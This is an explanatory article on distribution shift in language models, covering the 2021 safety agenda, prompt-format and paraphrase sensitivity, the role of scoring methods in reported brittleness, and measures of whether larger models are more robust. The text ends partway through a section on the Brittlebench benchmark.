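# Prompt format, temporal drift and altered tasks as distribution shift in language models

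## What was the 2021 concern, and what does it mean for a language model?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. Engineers usually test a model on examples from the same source as its training data, so a high score indicates how well it will do on similar data. After release, the model's inputs depend on its users and on changes in the world, and they may differ from the data it was trained and tested on. A shift counts as natural when it arises without anyone trying to make the model fail, as when a company starts selling its voice assistant in a new country or a word changes its meaning. Accuracy tends to fall under such shifts, often with no visible sign of a problem.

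In 2021 four researchers put this weakness on a widely read list of open problems in machine learning safety. Most of their examples came from roads and financial markets. Researchers have since turned to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and found what looks like the same weakness in three forms. A model's score can change with the wording and layout of a question. It can also drop on events that happened after the training data ends, or when someone alters the details or rules of a familiar problem. Whether these are the 2021 problem depends first on what a shift is, and then on what the four researchers asked for.

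### Changed inputs and changed answers

Write x for an input and y for the right answer to it. Training examples come from a probability distribution P(x, y) and the examples met in deployment from another, Q(x, y). A shift has occurred whenever P and Q differ. Either distribution splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Here P(x) describes how often each input turns up, and P(y | x) describes which answers are right for a given input.

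In covariate shift, only the inputs change, so Q(x) differs from P(x) while Q(y | x) equals P(y | x). An example is a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings and used in a noisy street. The sounds are new, but the right transcript is still whatever the speaker said. In concept shift, the right answers change, so Q(y | x) differs from P(y | x). The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a word that signalled a negative opinion before it became slang for something good. A model trained on old reviews mistakes the new, positive use for a negative one.

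*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the significance of a difference between P and Q depends on which features changed and how robust the system is, so a difference is not in itself a failure.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, was an early statement of the problem for AI safety. It describes training a model on one distribution, p₀, and deploying it on another, p*. They wanted the model to perform well often on p*, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Their running example was a cleaning robot that had learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors and would do damage with them in an office.

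They also explained why the standard fix is fragile. If only the inputs have shifted, an engineer can weight each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), so that inputs common in deployment count for more, and then retrain as if the data had come from p*. But unless the two distributions are close, a few examples can get enormous weights and make the estimate useless. Nobody can check that only the inputs have shifted, because deployment data mostly arrive without correct answers, so a system that relies on this assumption can fail silently.

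### What the 2021 list asked for

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, September 2021) revised and extended the 2016 agenda. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, two of its four authors, had also worked on the earlier paper. It groups the open problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and divides robustness into defence against deliberate attackers and "Black Swan and Tail Risk Robustness". It cites the essayist Nassim Taleb, who uses "Black Swan" to mean a rare event of extreme impact that past experience gave little reason to expect.

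Their first example was the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, then to one another, and wiped out a trillion dollars in minutes. Stop signs are a more instructive example. A stop sign may be tilted, half hidden or made of lights, and sometimes a driver should ignore it because it is printed on a shirt or a traffic officer is holding it upside down. Each such case is rare, but there are many of them, and a mistake can kill. They also argued that matching human performance would not be enough, since the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 showed how badly groups of people handle rare events. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), a summary for general readers, added photographs of other unusual road scenes, including an ambulance in front of a green light and birds on the road.

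They doubted that more of the same kind of data would solve this, noting that models trained on internet data and petabytes of driving footage were still not robust to unusual road scenes. They accepted that data and parameter count largely shape the performance of many systems, and concluded that researchers should create highly unusual data, since experience of strange situations makes a system more robust. In a later forum post, Hendrycks and a co-author stated the general point that higher accuracy on familiar data does not necessarily bring high robustness. Hendrycks gave an example in a newsletter comment on the list. Software reads ordinary handwritten digits almost perfectly, but nobody had built a digit reader that was reliable on atypical ones. He thought reliability might still be missing when systems were superhuman in important respects.

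Hendrycks and colleagues made two further requests that matter for language models. They wrote that models will need to adapt to an evolving world, because developers cannot anticipate everything during training, and that benchmarks should prioritize "wild" distribution shifts over "mild" ones. For these two terms they cite Benoit Mandelbrot and Richard Hudson's book on financial markets, in which mild randomness averages out and wild randomness means one event can outweigh the rest. In the list, though, a wild shift is one that causes a large drop in accuracy. They expected steady progress on the whole problem, which they rated as receiving some attention at the leading conferences.

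The 2021 text does not mention prompt formatting. Prompts, the text a user gives a model, come up only in the part on monitoring, under capabilities that designers do not know about. Users of one image system had found that adding the words "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request made the pictures markedly better. The text treats this as a sign that models have hidden abilities and draws no conclusion about how fragile a model's score is. Treating prompts, the passage of time and altered tasks as the language-model forms of the robustness problem is therefore an interpretation that needs an argument.

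### From stop signs to prompts

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of web pages, books and code. The collection contains little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. Developers then usually apply instruction tuning, which trains the model further on written instructions paired with good responses, so that it carries out a request where it might otherwise just continue the text. Users can also teach the model a task in the prompt by showing it some solved examples before the question, which is called few-shot prompting.

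This history makes it hard to say what P is. Pretraining and instruction tuning each have their own distribution, and the pretraining text covers so much that few inputs lie clearly outside it. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers created a clear case by training a small model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then giving it stories with mistakes. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), pretraining has two opposite effects. It makes many new domains less foreign, because the model has probably seen something like them. It also lets a model look robust on any benchmark that resembles the pretraining data, while a change in the task's rules or the prompt's style can still cause errors.

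Decay over time has the clearest support in the 2021 text, which explicitly calls for models that adapt to an evolving world. Some of this decay is pure concept shift, in which the right answer to a question changes but the wording doesn't, as when someone asks who leads a country.

An altered task, such as a well-known puzzle with one condition changed, is like a stop sign on a shirt. Both put something familiar in a setting that reverses the right response. Strictly speaking, the altered puzzle is covariate shift, because its full text contains everything needed to answer it. But for a model that relies on the familiar part and overlooks the changed condition, it works like concept shift.

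Prompt wording is a less obvious case of distribution shift. Instruction tuning exposes a model to only some phrasings, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports, citing earlier research, that tuned models still do worse on valid phrasings that were absent from their training. The input x changes while its meaning and the right answer stay the same, which fits the standard definition of covariate shift.

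Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tested this reading in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They took English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI's models, and grouped them by date, type of user and place. They tuned one copy of a small model on prompts from one group and a second copy on prompts from the group used for testing, and GPT-4o judged which copy answered better. Copies tuned on prompts from a different place than the test prompts lost 88 percent of the comparisons and won 1 percent. Copies tuned on older prompts lost 44 percent and won 37 percent. A model with 14 billion parameters lost about as often as one from the same family with 7 billion.

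The result supports treating changes in prompts as a real shift. The average loss of 73 percent is the share of contests lost to a better-matched rival, which can be high even when the rival's answers are only slightly better. The size of the shift also predicts the harm poorly. Prompts from different types of user were more similar (0.61, where 1 means identical) than prompts from different dates (0.54), yet the change of users did far more harm. This may be partly because both copies in the comparison over time drew on overlapping months.

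One objection to this interpretation is that Hendrycks and colleagues worried about events outside prior experience that cause deaths or large financial losses, such as a market crash. Extra newlines, typos and rephrasings happen every day, and pretraining text is full of them. Format effects also may not involve a shift. Two layouts may both be common in the training data and still produce different scores, in which case the model is inconsistent within P and there need not be a gap between P and Q. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* adds that language models show some resilience to mild covariate shifts but degrade abruptly under severe ones, such as a move to another language or to specialist jargon.

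The best argument for counting small prompt changes as wild shifts is that the 2021 paper defined a wild shift by its effect. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between few-shot examples can move accuracy by 30 points. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and odd spacing lowered even the largest models' scores by several points. A change that looks mild can evidently have a wild effect. Prompt wording is therefore a fair test of the everyday reliability that any safe system needs, but it would be a stretch to treat good results on it as evidence about Black Swans.

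### What would count as a reduction

Scale means the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), data and computing power used in training. It is easy to confuse with recency, because newer models also receive more training after pretraining, and many write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers increasingly look to this later training for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of this year's International AI Safety Report. So if a 2026 model handles a change that made a 2022 model fail, scale may not be the reason. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers need models from the same family, built in the same way.

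"Reduced" is also ambiguous. Suppose a shift lowers a small model's accuracy from 60 to 52 percent and a large model's from 90 to 88 percent. The small model loses 8 percentage points and the large one loses 2. But errors rise by a fifth in both, from 40 to 48 per hundred questions for the small model and from 10 to 12 for the large one. The large model is clearly the better one to use, but whether it is less sensitive to the shift depends on whether sensitivity means points of accuracy lost or the relative increase in errors.

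Effective robustness, a yardstick from image recognition, is accuracy under shift above what ordinary accuracy predicts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 models through 213 test conditions and argued that ordinary accuracy muddies the comparison. A model that falls from 80 to 75 percent ends up below one that falls from 90 to 76, although it has lost much less. They therefore plotted accuracy under shift against ordinary accuracy for standard models, fitted a line on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones), and measured how far a given model f sits above that line:

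ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is ordinary accuracy, acc₂ is accuracy under the shift, and β gives the accuracy the line predicts. A model with ρ = 0 is exactly as robust as its ordinary accuracy predicts.

In the worked example, the small model's odds of a right answer fall from 60:40 to 52:48, which multiplies them by 0.72. If the odds for all standard models fell by the same factor, a model at 90 percent would drop to 86.7 percent. The large model scores 88 percent, which is 1.3 points higher, so it counts as slightly more robust, though a different trend line could reverse that result.

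By this measure the early evidence on scale was discouraging. Taori and colleagues found that most techniques for making models robust did not improve robustness to natural shifts. Larger and more varied training sets were the main exception, but their best gains on newly collected test images were only one or two points. Variety seems to have mattered more than size. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) states that adding more data of the same kind leaves effective robustness unchanged. The gains from large-scale pretraining could also disappear during fine-tuning. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, saw them appear partway through and vanish by the end. In language, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution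 Robustness*, compared models on seven datasets and found that pretrained models such as BERT lost much less performance under shift than older designs, but that larger versions were not necessarily more robust.

Effective robustness is hard to apply to today's language models. It requires a test that represents ordinary conditions, and *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that the original version uses only one. Companies train their language models on different and mostly secret data, so a test that is ordinary for one model may be a distribution shift for another.

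The measures also conflict on real results. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports how Alibaba's Qwen3 models perform when the same text is split into unusual chunks. On a multilingual question-answering test, the score with the usual splitting rose with model size from 47.56 to 65.33, and the share of that score lost with the unusual splitting fell from 14.65 to 10.84 percent. The paper describes this as a modest gain in robustness. The table shows the other measures, using 100 minus the score as a proxy for errors.

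| Model | Ordinary score | Score under shift | Points lost | Rise in errors | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (invented) | 60 | 52 | 8 | 20% | 0.72 |
| Large model (invented) | 90 | 88 | 2 | 20% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 40.6 | 7.0 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 58.2 | 7.1 | 20% | 0.74 |

The larger Qwen model loses the same number of points as the smaller one, and its errors rise proportionally more. It looks more robust only when the loss is measured as a share of the original score.

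Raw drops are also hard to compare because a weak model starts with a lower score and has less room to fall. In *SAGE* (2026), which used automatically generated variants of a multiple-choice test, scores fell by about 22 points for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and about 36 points for one with 70 billion. The open models scored between 32 and 38 percent on the altered questions, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so the small models had fallen almost as far as they could.

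These measures mean little if the shifted test is simply harder. Taori and colleagues could rule this out for one of their main comparisons because people classified the old and new photographs about equally well. But arithmetic problems with longer numbers are harder for anyone, so some of the drop in a model's performance comes from the added difficulty rather than the shift.

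## How much do wording and format change a model's score?

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answers or score when the prompt changes but its meaning stays the same. A new layout doesn't make a question harder or easier, so any resulting change in score must come from the model or from how testers mark its answers. Researchers disagree about which matters more.

The dispute matters because most benchmarks for comparing models come with a single prompt template, the fixed wording and layout into which the tester inserts each question. A different template might change the scores and which model scores highest.

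### Searching for the best and worst format

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) asked how much a model's score could change if a user chose a different but equally reasonable prompt layout. Their tool, FormatSpread, uses a grammar to generate layouts with the same meaning, then searches for those with the highest and lowest scores.

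The grammar builds a prompt from fields. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The descriptor can appear in capitals, in lower case or with an initial capital. A spacer, such as a line break or a semicolon, joins the fields. Lists of options also have a numbering style (A and B, or I and II) and a wrapper, such as round or square brackets.

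Two formats count as equivalent if the same grammar rules produce both from the same descriptors. Only casing, separators, spacers and list styles may differ. Replacing "Passage" with "Text" would break the equivalence, since even a close synonym might alter the meaning. Sclar and colleagues also ruled out combinations that nobody would naturally write, such as a line break inside each field when the fields themselves share a line. Here is an invented question in two equivalent formats:

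```
Which word comes first in the sentence? Answer A or B.
SENTENCE: The train left before noon.
OPTIONS:
CHOICE (A): noon; CHOICE (B): train
ANSWER:
```

```
Which word comes first in the sentence? Answer I or II.
Sentence - The train left before noon.
Options -
Choice [I] - noon, Choice [II] - train
Answer -
```

The right answer is B in the first and II in the second. FormatSpread changes the option labels everywhere, including in the instruction, so the prompt stays coherent.

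If m(p) is a model's accuracy with format p, the spread is the best score minus the worst across the set of formats:

spread = max m(p) − min m(p)

Computing this directly is expensive. Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each takes 320,000 answers for one model and one task. FormatSpread saves most of that work with Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among options with unknown pay-offs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. The program keeps a Beta distribution for each format, a curve over its possible accuracies, and centres it at first on the score of the task's original format. If that score was 60 percent, every format starts with Beta(7.5, 5), which has a mean of 7.5/12.5 = 0.6. Each round then has three steps:

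1. Draw one random accuracy from each format's curve.
2. Take the format with the highest draw and test it on 20 new questions.
3. Add its right answers to the first number of its curve and its wrong answers to the second.

After a format gets 16 of 20 questions right, its curve becomes Beta(23.5, 9), with a mean of 0.72. The program tests the format with the highest draw, so promising formats get more tests, but a format with few tests has a wide curve and is still tested occasionally. Halfway through the budget, the program switches to the lowest draw to find the worst format, keeping the earlier counts. With 51,200 answers, its estimate of the spread was within 1 point of the true value. Dividing the same budget evenly among the formats gave an estimate within 4 points.

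For their main experiment, Sclar and colleagues sampled 10 formats for each of 53 multiple-choice or classification tasks. They tested models from 2023 or earlier, mainly the open Llama 2 and Falcon families, and kept the solved examples and their order fixed so that only the layout varied. They mostly used log-likelihood scoring, which treats the listed answer with the highest probability as the model's choice, even if the model would have written something else.

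The median spread was 7.5 points. For a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting. The largest spread was 76 points, for Llama-2-13B.

The median spread is hard to interpret by itself. Spread is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so it grows with the number of formats. Going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points for about 17 percent of tasks, and with 320 formats the median spread for Llama-2-70B was 17 points. Sampling noise also inflates the spread. If ten formats were equally good and a model's answers under each were independent, a test of 1,000 questions could still show an average spread of about 5 points. The real noise is smaller because all formats face the same questions, but a spread of a few points means little. The standard deviation across formats is a steadier measure, and its median was about 4 points when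 Sclar and colleagues tried 500 formats per task.

Changing the prompt format can also reverse the ranking of two models. In comparisons of Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, when one model led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under a second format 14 percent of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76 percent of those reversals. The reversal rate was also 14 percent for Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B, but both leads were significant in fewer than half of those cases.

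No format suited every model, either. When one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model only 56 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Sclar and colleagues also could not predict the effect of successive small edits. Two edits in a row moved accuracy in the same direction in about a third of cases, the rate expected if the three scores came in random order. They recommend that researchers who compare models report a range of scores across formats, although someone building a product needs only one format that works.

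### How a colon can change the answer

In one of the 53 tasks, the model had to classify a short passage by whether the stereotype in it concerned gender, profession, race or religion. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 percent. Log-likelihood scoring always selects one of the listed labels, and random guessing among four would be right about 25 percent of the time. With the colons, the model was probably favouring a label that was rarely correct.

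Two papers from 2021 explain how a prompt can have this effect. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) mainly tested GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time. A typical prompt contained a few film reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and then a new review. The model's answer was whichever of the two words it gave the higher probability. Reordering four solved examples raised the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54 percent, close to chance, to 93 percent.

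"Calibrate Before Use" found that GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt and labels near its end. A label's position could outweigh its frequency. After three positive example reviews and a final negative one, the model called nearly 90 percent of new reviews negative. It also favoured words that are common in the pretraining text. On a test with 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

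To measure the lean directly, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A", which expresses no opinion. The two labels should then get 50 percent each. With one negative and one positive example in the prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8 percent. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input and chooses the label with the larger result:

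p(label | review) / p(label | "N/A")

Suppose a review gets 60 percent for "Positive" and 40 percent for "Negative". Dividing these by 0.618 and 0.382 gives 0.97 and 1.05, so the corrected answer is "Negative". This correction improved average accuracy by up to 30 points and reduced the variation between prompts. For one prompt that produced many false positives, raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50 to 68 percent would have given 94 percent accuracy. The prompt had shifted all the model's probabilities towards "Positive", but they still separated positive reviews from negative ones.

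Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, saw the same pattern when they tried all 24 orders of four examples. On film reviews, some orders scored over 85 percent and others about 50 percent, and in most of the failing prompts the model gave one label far too often. They found better orders without knowing any right answers, by having the model write test inputs and choosing orders that gave a balanced mix of labels. For the largest GPT-2 model, this raised average accuracy on the reviews from 67 to 82 percent.

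Bias towards one label does not fully explain why example order affects scores. Lu and colleagues found that calibration raised accuracy but left large differences between orders. Good orders also failed to transfer between models. Across the 24 orders, the scores of GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters had a correlation of only 0.05. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that universally good orders are still difficult to identify.

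*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) looks for the cause of prompt sensitivity inside the model. Two equivalent prompts produce different internal states. To a first approximation, the resulting change in an answer's log-probability is at most the distance between those states multiplied by how steeply the log-probability changes with the state. In later layers the log-probability changed less steeply, but the distance grew, so this upper limit never came close to zero. The limit allows large changes without guaranteeing them, so the result helps explain why sensitivity persists but gives little indication of how large it should be.

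Only some of this is distribution shift. The bias towards "book" is a result of shift, because some topic words are much more common than others in the pretraining text, while all topics are equally common in the test. The bias towards the last example depends on the prompt itself, so it need not involve a shift.

### Rewording the instruction

FormatSpread leaves the wording of an instruction unchanged except for its option labels. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) paraphrased the instructions themselves. They generated the paraphrases with GPT-3.5, and annotators removed any that were wrong or off the task, leaving roughly 240 per task on one benchmark and 175 on another. The full study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test instances.

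They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every paraphrase puts the models in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word that lacks a given letter, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On harder reasoning tasks it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87, but one model still came first under one paraphrase of a task and ninth under another.

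The same edit could also help one model and hurt another in the same family. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the average accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

These differences might arise because some of the paraphrases had appeared in the models' training data. Mizrahi and colleagues checked this with instructions that people wrote after the models were trained, and the rankings were similarly inconsistent. However, OpenAI's models scored higher with the benchmarks' original instructions than with the average paraphrase in 72.5 percent of cases. Davinci, an early GPT-3 model, scored 21 points higher on average with the original wording. This could be because the models had seen the original instructions in training, or because benchmark creators write their instructions carefully. Mizrahi and colleagues distinguish this kind of research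 from work on distribution shift, because the item that the model has to classify never changes.

They argue that the right way to summarize a model's scores depends on the purpose. A company that puts every user's text into one fixed template can search for the template that works best, so the maximum score is the relevant one. Someone describing a model in general should report the average. The two can differ widely. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 74 percent with its best paraphrase of the prompt and 17 percent on average.

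Some of the study's most dramatic examples, however, suggest a problem with the marking. GPT-3.5 scored 4 percent when asked which of two words was longer, and 70 percent when the two words were in quotation marks. Random guessing would score about 50 percent. The model is unlikely to have picked the shorter word nearly every time. More probably, most of its replies were in a form that the marking script did not accept.

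### Does the marking create the sensitivity?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from scoring methods that mark right answers wrong, and do so more often with some templates than with others.

Log-likelihood scoring can record the wrong answer when a model replies in sentences. A chat model about to write "The answer is C" might give "The" a 98 percent chance of being the next word, A 0.5 percent and C 0.3 percent. The scorer compares only the option letters, so it records A. Some templates are more likely than others to produce a full sentence, and one template in the study includes an instruction to reply with "I have chosen option" followed by the choice.

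Rigid matching scores the model's written answer but accepts only certain forms. If the reference answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", a common word-overlap measure gives it half credit. This can affect models unevenly. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, a pattern-matching script failed to find any answer in 97.6 percent of replies from the 1.7-billion-parameter version of EuroLLM, but had no such failures with the 9-billion-parameter version. Comparing their scores would mostly measure how well the script handled each model's replies.

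Hua and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks, with 12 templates each. The models always output the most probable next word, which removed random variation. The researchers then compared the older scoring methods with a model judge, a language model used to grade another model's answer as correct or incorrect. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer.

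On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 varied between 25 and 90 percent under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.005 under the judge. Model rankings also became more consistent across templates. For the four open models, the average correlation between rankings under different templates, where 1 means an identical order, rose from 0.30 with log-likelihood scoring to 0.92 with the judge.

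| Benchmark | Rank correlation, older scoring | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none available | 0.81 | 88% |

The correlations in the first three rows cover the four open models, those for NarrativeQA cover four models, and the rest cover all seven. For the last column, people checked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

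MATH supports the objection particularly well. Its older scoring method already simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent ones, and its rankings were stable without a judge, so careful scoring rules can evidently produce stable rankings too.

Results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, are less favourable. The paper reports a correlation of 0.90 for this test, but that figure includes three commercial models, while the older scoring covered only the four open ones. Adding clearly stronger models makes a ranking look more stable, because they stay ahead under any template. For the four open models alone, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.50, so the template still considerably influenced their order.

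Errors by the judge probably don't explain the improvement. On ARC-Challenge, replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave almost the same results. Three students also marked 3,600 answers by hand, and across all the benchmarks their majority verdict closely matched the judge's. Agreement was lowest on NarrativeQA, where models answer questions about long stories in their own words.

Hua and colleagues also tested two older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 2 and raised average accuracy from 37 to 56 percent. They conclude that the variation had always come from the scoring and was not a flaw that newer models had fixed. *Brittlebench* and other recent tests directly address the separate question of whether larger or newer models vary less.

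That conclusion goes too far for the earlier experiments. Sclar and colleagues put at least one solved example in each prompt, which showed the model what form an answer should take. The multiple-choice templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* have no examples, so a model is much more likely to begin its answer with a sentence. The objection also doesn't apply to the film reviews. If GPT-3 gives "Negative" the highest probability after a positive review, it will write "Negative", which is wrong under any scoring method.

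Sclar and colleagues also tested written answers, counting a reply as right only if it began with the correct answer. The median spread rose from 7.5 points to between 12 and 28, depending on the model, partly because some formats led models to give no valid answer. Marking such a reply wrong is a scoring error if it gives the correct answer in different words, but a reply of irrelevant text is a real failure caused by the format.

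On the stereotype task, which format did better depended on the scoring method. With log-likelihood scoring, the version without colons scored 78 points higher. When Sclar and colleagues marked the written answers instead, the version with colons scored higher, by 61.2 to 33.2 percent. A claim that one format is better than another may therefore hold for only one scoring method.

Most later work partly accepts the objection. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on measuring what language models recommend to shoppers, points out that a new wording can change the form of a correct answer, its content, or both. It also warns that a model judge has its own prompt, whose wording may matter too. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) offers a benchmark for measuring sensitivity to the judge's prompt. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) measures how much a score depends on the template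 and how much of that dependence comes from failures to follow the required output format. The sensitivity it found ranged from almost nothing to more than the average score itself.

### Stable averages and stable answers

Even with a perfect judge, the average score can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under each of two templates. It may have missed the same 20 questions both times, or it may have missed 20 under the first template and a different 20 under the second, so that 40 answers changed between right and wrong. That is acceptable for someone comparing models, but for a person who asks a single question, the template may determine whether the answer is right.

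According to the human labels in *Flaw or Artifact?*, correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 220 of 300 questions (73 percent). The other 80 were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA Diamond, this happened for 24 of 50 questions.

Templates seem to affect correctness more than Hua and colleagues conclude from these figures, which they read as evidence of minimal impact. In their own results for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, average accuracy had a standard deviation of half a point, but 7 of the 50 questions that people checked had a different outcome under at least one template. Almost a third of MATH questions switched outcome, even though MATH had the most stable rankings of all.

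These counts also make the problem look larger than it would be for most users, because one dissenting template out of 12 is enough for a question to count. The same labels allow a fairer estimate. Hua and colleagues report Fleiss' κ, a measure of agreement between the templates beyond what chance would produce. If p is the share of answers that are right, the chance that two randomly chosen templates disagree about a question is

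(1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p)

The second factor is never more than one half, so with κ = 0.67 on GPQA Diamond, two templates disagree on at most about 16 percent of questions. For all six benchmarks together, where κ is 0.81, the limit is about 9 percent. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, with κ = 0.77 and accuracy near 90 percent, the estimate is about 4 percent. Changing the template therefore affects a minority of answers, but a sizable one on a hard test.

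Prompt changes should alter answers most often on hard questions. When two options have almost the same probability, a small change in the prompt can reverse their order. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, found a related pattern when they altered parts of the question but not the template. Accuracy was lower when answers were less stable, with a correlation of −0.88.

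The 73 percent also includes questions that the model got wrong every time. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, excludes such questions from its main measure of robustness, because a model that always fails is consistent but not reliable. The share of questions with stable answers must be lower among those that the model can answer under at least one template.

The thesis also measures how much the usual comparison of templates misses. It first finds the gap between the best and worst template on each question and averages those gaps. It then averages each template's scores over all questions and finds the gap between the best and worst averages. The second gap can never be larger than the first. If one template succeeds only on the first of two questions and another succeeds only on the second, both score 50 percent and the gap between their averages is zero, even though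 the gap on each question is as large as it can be.

In the thesis's tests of four models with up to 8 billion parameters, the gap between template averages was on average 54 percent smaller than the question-level gap. It was over 70 percent smaller on four of the eleven test datasets, but only 15 percent smaller on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on almost every question. The thesis scored answers by word overlap with a reference, so the scoring method may have caused some of these gaps.

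It also argues that log-likelihood scoring, which Hua and colleagues say can exaggerate a model's sensitivity, can hide it too. The right option only has to stay slightly more probable than the others, so a model can look stable by this measure while the text it writes changes a great deal.

An average score can also hide changes on whole tasks. *CaLLM* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 on 19 tasks with two templates, one of them the model's own chat format. The average scores were 0.34 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. But with the chat format, scores fell by 0.4 to 0.8 on tasks that required written text and rose by about as much on classification and multiple-choice tasks.

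## Are larger and newer models less sensitive to prompts?

Early experiments suggested that larger models were no less sensitive to wording. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) generated ten paraphrases of each open-ended request in a set and scored models' replies to all eleven wordings. Among Meta's Llama-2-chat models, released in 2023, the average score rose from 19.5 out of 100 with 7 billion parameters to 29.2 with 70 billion, but the standard deviation across wordings also rose, from 13.3 to 15.6 points. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 55 on the best wording of each request and 9 on the worst. Cao and colleagues concluded that larger models do better on average without becoming more robust.

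Part of that increase is arithmetic, because a model's scores have little room to vary when their average is very low. For scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of p, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.40 for the smallest model and 0.45 for the largest. The measured standard deviations were 34 percent of this limit at 7 billion parameters, 38 percent at 13 billion and 34 percent at 70 billion, so by this measure larger size neither reduced sensitivity nor increased it.

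### Hard questions and fragile answers

*Brittlebench*, which researchers at Meta published in October 2026, covers newer models and many more kinds of change. Its main experiment used six multiple-choice benchmarks and eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and six open Llama and Qwen models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. The changes fall into four groups:

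- Word-level noise consists of typos, missing small words such as "of", stray spaces, and words run together or split in two.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added text gives the model a persona, makes an emotional appeal or restates the question at greater length.
- Paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, replace words, rearrange sentences or reword the question freely.

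The typos are heavy, with each word having a 50 percent chance of getting one at the default setting. To check that the questions still made sense, the researchers had GPT-5 examine 2,400 examples of the four riskiest changes, and it found only five that had lost information needed for the answer. On a smaller sample, GPT-5's verdicts matched those of three human experts 94 percent of the time.

A model can get a question wrong because the question is hard or because the wording threw it off. *Brittlebench* separates the two by splitting the variance of the results. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

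Var(Y) = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance within a question

The first term is large when a model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second is large when the model gets the same question right under one phrasing and wrong under another. The brittleness score is the second term's share of the total.

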